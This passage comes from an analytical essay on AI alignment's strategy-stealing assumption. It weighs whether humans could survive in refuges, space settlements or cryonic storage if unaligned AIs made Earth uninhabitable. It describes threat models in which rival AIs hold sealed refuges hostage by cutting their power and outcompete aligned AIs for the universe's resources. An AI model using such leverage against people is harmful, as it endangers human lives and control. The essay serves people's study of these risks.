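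People inside would also have to defend the refuge. In 1994, two former crew members who feared for the safety of Biosphere 2's second crew opened five of its doors and smashed glass panels in its ventilation system. The New York Times (2019) wrote that this effectively ended the experiment. The air that came in was breathable, which it would not be if the refuge were built to keep out poisonous air. Attackers might also be able to cut the power without reaching the building. When researchers cut the power in the second Chinese trial for up to four hours at a time, carbon dioxide rose by 250 to 310 parts per million an hour. At that rate, it would reach 4%, which American safety authorities class as immediately dangerous, in about six days.

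Weapons that favour the attacker would help people close a polluter's factories, but the same weapons endanger those people once they live in a few sealed buildings.

### Settlements in space

Space could eventually hold far more people than Earth. In the 1970s, the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed large rotating space stations with farms inside, and argued that the asteroids contain enough material to build stations with thousands of times Earth's land area. If he was right, a large share of the solar system would provide far more living space than a large share of Earth.

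Present technology is a long way from keeping people alive without Earth. Nobody has spent much more than three days on another world, and no more than about twenty people have ever been in space at once. Ellery found that the Moon has plenty of oxygen and water, which life-support systems also recycle best. Carbon and nitrogen are scarce there, so settlers would have to bring them from Earth and recycle them carefully. The International Space Station was recycling 70% to 80% of its water and oxygen when he wrote. NASA has since raised the figure for water to 98%, but the crew's food still comes from Earth.

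Martian soil contains perchlorates, salts that are toxic to most plants at the levels found there. *Long-Term Space Nutrition* reports that none of the three available imitations of Martian soil can support plant growth, even with added nutrients.

For the first few decades, a ruined Earth would probably be a better refuge than the Moon or Mars, because it has carbon, nitrogen, water and normal gravity. Space becomes attractive if Earth's surface gets too hot to cool a building, or if the AIs that ruined the planet want the land. But people would have to build space settlements before then, and the first ones would hold very few people.

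### Storing people

Another possibility is to preserve people and revive them once there is somewhere to live. This would take the least space, since storage tanks for 8 billion bodies would fit into a few cubic kilometres. Since 1967, a few organisations have stored several hundred people in liquid nitrogen at −196°C, but only after they had died, and nobody knows how to revive them.

Smaller pieces of living tissue do survive deep cold. Frozen human embryos have developed into healthy babies after 30 years, and in 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota successfully transplanted rat kidneys that they had stored for up to 100 days. A human brain is much larger than a rat's kidney, and even slight damage might erase what makes someone the same person. Advanced AIs might solve this problem, or learn to scan brains and run people as software, in which case those people would need electricity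 but not air, but nobody has a good basis for saying when. People would have to choose storage before anyone had shown that revival works, and many would refuse.

If storage did work, it would allow the most attractive version of the defence. Aligned AIs could store everyone, win their share of the universe, repair Earth and then wake people up on it, so the loss of a habitable Earth would be temporary. The planet would begin to cool once the machines that heated it stopped, although the deep ocean would stay warm for centuries. However, the plan would require the polluting AIs to leave or shut down, and the aligned AIs to stay aligned all that time with no owner awake to correct them.

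### When there is nobody left to ask

Christiano's point about human fragility matters most here. For an AI, "do what this human wants" is a simple goal, even though the person's wishes are complicated, because the AI can keep consulting the person. If the person dies, the AI has to rely instead on a description of everything the person would have wanted, which is long, uncertain and impossible to check.

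An aligned AI has to keep its owner alive, sane and in contact, which takes resources that its rivals can spend on growth. An AI that makes paperclips doesn't have this disadvantage, because its goal is just as clear after Earth becomes uninhabitable and it can replace any machine it loses. Carlsmith included this disadvantage in his list of ways the strategy-stealing assumption might fail, observing that good values may require protecting "frail biological humans".

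An aligned AI could prepare by building a detailed model of its owner, or by asking for instructions in advance. That might be enough to run a company as its owner would want, but it is less likely to be enough to decide what to do with a galaxy, because people have yet to work out what they would want from one. If nobody survives to work that out, the AIs may keep control of 99% of the universe's resources while the purpose of holding them is lost.

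A refuge keeps the owners alive but gathers them in a few places that a rival can threaten. A rival that can cut off the power for a week can demand much of their share in return for leaving it on.

Industry might make Earth uninhabitable in the same few years that it starts to expand into space. Aligned AIs that had to spend those years building and guarding refuges could fall behind in claiming space, and the loss could be permanent. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk suggested that a race to launch space probes might disadvantage people who want more time to reflect, and thought it about 80% likely that defence has the advantage in space, in which case whoever claims a region first can probably keep it. But refuges for a few million people would cost little in an economy that had grown a thousandfold, and an aligned side that had already lost the planet could adopt the fastest industry available.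 The effect on its share might therefore be small if the refuges were ready early.

### What people want besides influence

Christiano also listed "other preferences" among the ways the assumption can fail. People want things besides long-run influence, and they cannot compete with the resources they use for those things.

In a passage Wei Dai quoted in the comments, Christiano proposed to deal with this by counting only people's preferences about the long term. People who care less about the long term then count for less, which may give unaligned AIs a one-time advantage but does not change how the competition works afterwards.

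The advantage is small when people hold a large majority of resources. Suppose people own 99% of resources and use half of them for long-run influence, while an unaligned AI uses all of its 1%. The people then have 49.5 times as much long-run influence as the AI, or 98% of the total. If they used only a tenth of their resources this way, they would still have about 91%.

Wei Dai called this answer "too glib". He objected that people might now give too little weight to the distant future. If they would give it much more after careful thought, even a one-time advantage for unaligned AIs could lose them much of what the universe might have been worth. When applied to the fate of Earth, Christiano's simplification gives too little weight to the near future. Someone who wants to grow old in their home town, and wants their neighbours to do the same, has preferences about the next few decades.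 Counting only long-term preferences leaves these out, so the loss of a habitable planet automatically counts for almost nothing.

In the toy model's terms, the defence assumes that V, the value the owners place on a habitable Earth, is close to zero. A good refuge would lower V for the people inside, since they would no longer need the planet to survive, but they would still lose most of the life they had shared it with.

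The largest loss would be the people without a place in a refuge. Refuges for 80 million people would hold ten million times as many as Biosphere 2 did and still leave out 99% of humanity. Most owners have relatives, friends and compatriots who would be among those left out.

Other species would fare even worse. According to Ellery, Biosphere 2 held 3,800 species, out of perhaps 10 million on Earth. Most of its vertebrate species and all of its pollinating insects soon died out, even though people worked full time to maintain the habitat. Seed banks and frozen tissue could preserve much of the genetic information, but not a reef or a forest, in which thousands of species depend on each other.

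A share of the universe also can't replace particular places. Many people would mourn Venice even if a space station held a perfect copy of it. Some owners may care so much about the distant future that they would accept all these losses for a larger share of it, and an AI aligned with them would help them make that trade. Everyone else would then lose the Earth too, including people who had no AI and no share of the universe.
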